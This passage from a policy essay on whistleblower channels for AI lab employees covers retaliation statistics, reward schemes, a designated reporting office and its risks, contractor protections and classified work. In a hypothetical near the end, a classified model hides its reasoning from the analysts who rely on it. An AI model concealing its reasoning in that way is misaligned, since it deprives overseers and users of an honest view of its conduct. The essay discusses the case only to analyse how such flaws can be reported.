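- Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43% to 57%.
- Half made their first report to someone outside the organization, but at least 83% made their last one outside.
- Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, and two of those four later lost it.

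The turn to outsiders fits Drake's case and suggests that when an office ignores reports, some people will eventually go to the press. The finding on motives also supports a generous reading of "solely" in the federal immunity.

The other numbers need more caution. Beri and Baker acknowledge that they studied only successful and famous cases, so the sample can't show what stops people from reporting at all. Anonymous whistleblowers rarely become famous, which probably explains most of the finding on anonymity. Retaliation also makes a case more newsworthy, so the true rate of retaliation may be lower than the rate in the sample. Even if the 30 had been a random sample of all whistleblowers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

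Beri and Baker's ten recommendations include bans on retaliation, anonymous reporting, strong cybersecurity, enough staff, and advisers who can help an employee decide whether she has reasonable cause to suspect a violation. They would also pay whistleblowers a share of any penalty, perhaps a larger one than the SEC's 10% to 30% because AI employees give up such lucrative careers.

Rewards that pay whistleblowers a share of penalties suit AI safety poorly under current law. A danger that breaks no law leads to no penalty, so the person who reports it would receive nothing. Even if a breach of SB 53 drew the maximum penalty of $1 million, a 30% share would be $300,000, much less than the equity Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose when he left OpenAI. A fixed payment for an important report would work better, though the office would need some way other than the penalty to decide which reports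 are important.

The recommendation about staffing is easier to support. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that 30 to 50 people sift them, or roughly 500 to 830 tips per person. An AI office would receive far fewer, but its staff might need days to understand a single evaluation report. Bommasani and colleagues want governments to collect reports of harm that occurs after AI models are released, and the office could compare employees' reports with these. If three hospitals had reported the same failure that an employee described, the office would have a good reason to investigate her complaint first.

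### Objections to a designated office

Developers could gain too much influence over the office. Few people understand frontier models well, and many of them work for developers or hope to. An official who expects to join OpenAI may be reluctant to antagonize it. Congress could restrict such moves, but strict limits would make it harder to hire competent people. Letting employees also report directly to Congress would reduce the damage if developers did gain too much influence.

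An office that stored secrets from every developer would also be an attractive target for spies. The federal government lost the background investigation records of more than 20 million people in a breach discovered in 2015. The office could reduce this risk by inspecting evidence on the developer's premises and keeping only its conclusions. It would never need to store model weights. Employees could also reveal technical details only as the office needed them.

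Political control is the objection best supported by recent events. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* allows the President to remove the intelligence inspector general if he gives Congress detailed reasons 30 days in advance. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the President has fired nearly 20 inspectors general across the government, and that his administration put a hold on funding for their coordinating council in 2025. An AI office under similar control might pursue a developer that had criticized the president and ignore complaints about one that supported him. Giving the director a fixed term would help somewhat. Automatically sending complaints to both parties' committee leaders when a deadline passed would help more, because no official could then hold up a complaint indefinitely by doing nothing.

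The government is also a customer of AI developers. In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Officials who want a model quickly may not welcome a report that would delay it. This conflict of interest is only partial, because a customer has good reasons to want honest information about what it is buying. Still, the officials who buy models shouldn't decide which complaints about those models deserve investigation.

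Under 41 U.S.C. § 4712, a federal contractor also may not fire an employee for telling Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The employee doesn't have to identify a violation of law, and can eventually sue if fired. A parallel statute covers defense contractors. These laws may already protect staff at developers that sell models to the government, although a court might require the danger to have some connection with the contract. They don't give employees immunity from trade secret claims.

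### When a laboratory's own work is classified

The government usually can't classify a developer's own research. Under Executive Order 13526, officials may classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. They could therefore classify a model built for the NSA, but not normally one built for ordinary customers. Nuclear weapons design is an exception. The government reads the Atomic Energy Act as making such information secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, so a transcript of a commercial model explaining how to build a warhead could be classified.

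Suppose a developer builds a classified model for the NSA, and a tester finds that it hides its reasoning from the analysts who rely on it. She can't send her evidence to California's attorney general or show it to a lawyer who lacks the necessary clearance and permission. The federal immunity wouldn't protect her if she did, because it covers only liability under trade secret law. She can go to the Defense Department's inspector general, who receives urgent concerns from NSA contractors' employees, or to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community.

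She is better off in one respect than a colleague who tests commercial models. The flaw is probably a serious deficiency in an intelligence activity, so she can use the channel to Congress even if she doesn't suspect a violation of law. A 2024 amendment also protects some people who properly disclose classified information to an inspector general even though they lack clearance for it. They must still follow the rules on storing or removing documents, so she still shouldn't take the evaluation report home.

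The channel is much less useful if she realizes that the company's commercial model has the same flaw. Hospitals that use the commercial model aren't carrying out an intelligence activity, so her warning about them probably doesn't qualify as an "urgent concern." She could warn other authorities using only unclassified evidence from the commercial model, but she would have to avoid revealing what she learned from the classified one. If she later wanted to write publicly about models that hide their reasoning, she might have to submit the essay to the government first, even if every example came from her commercial work.
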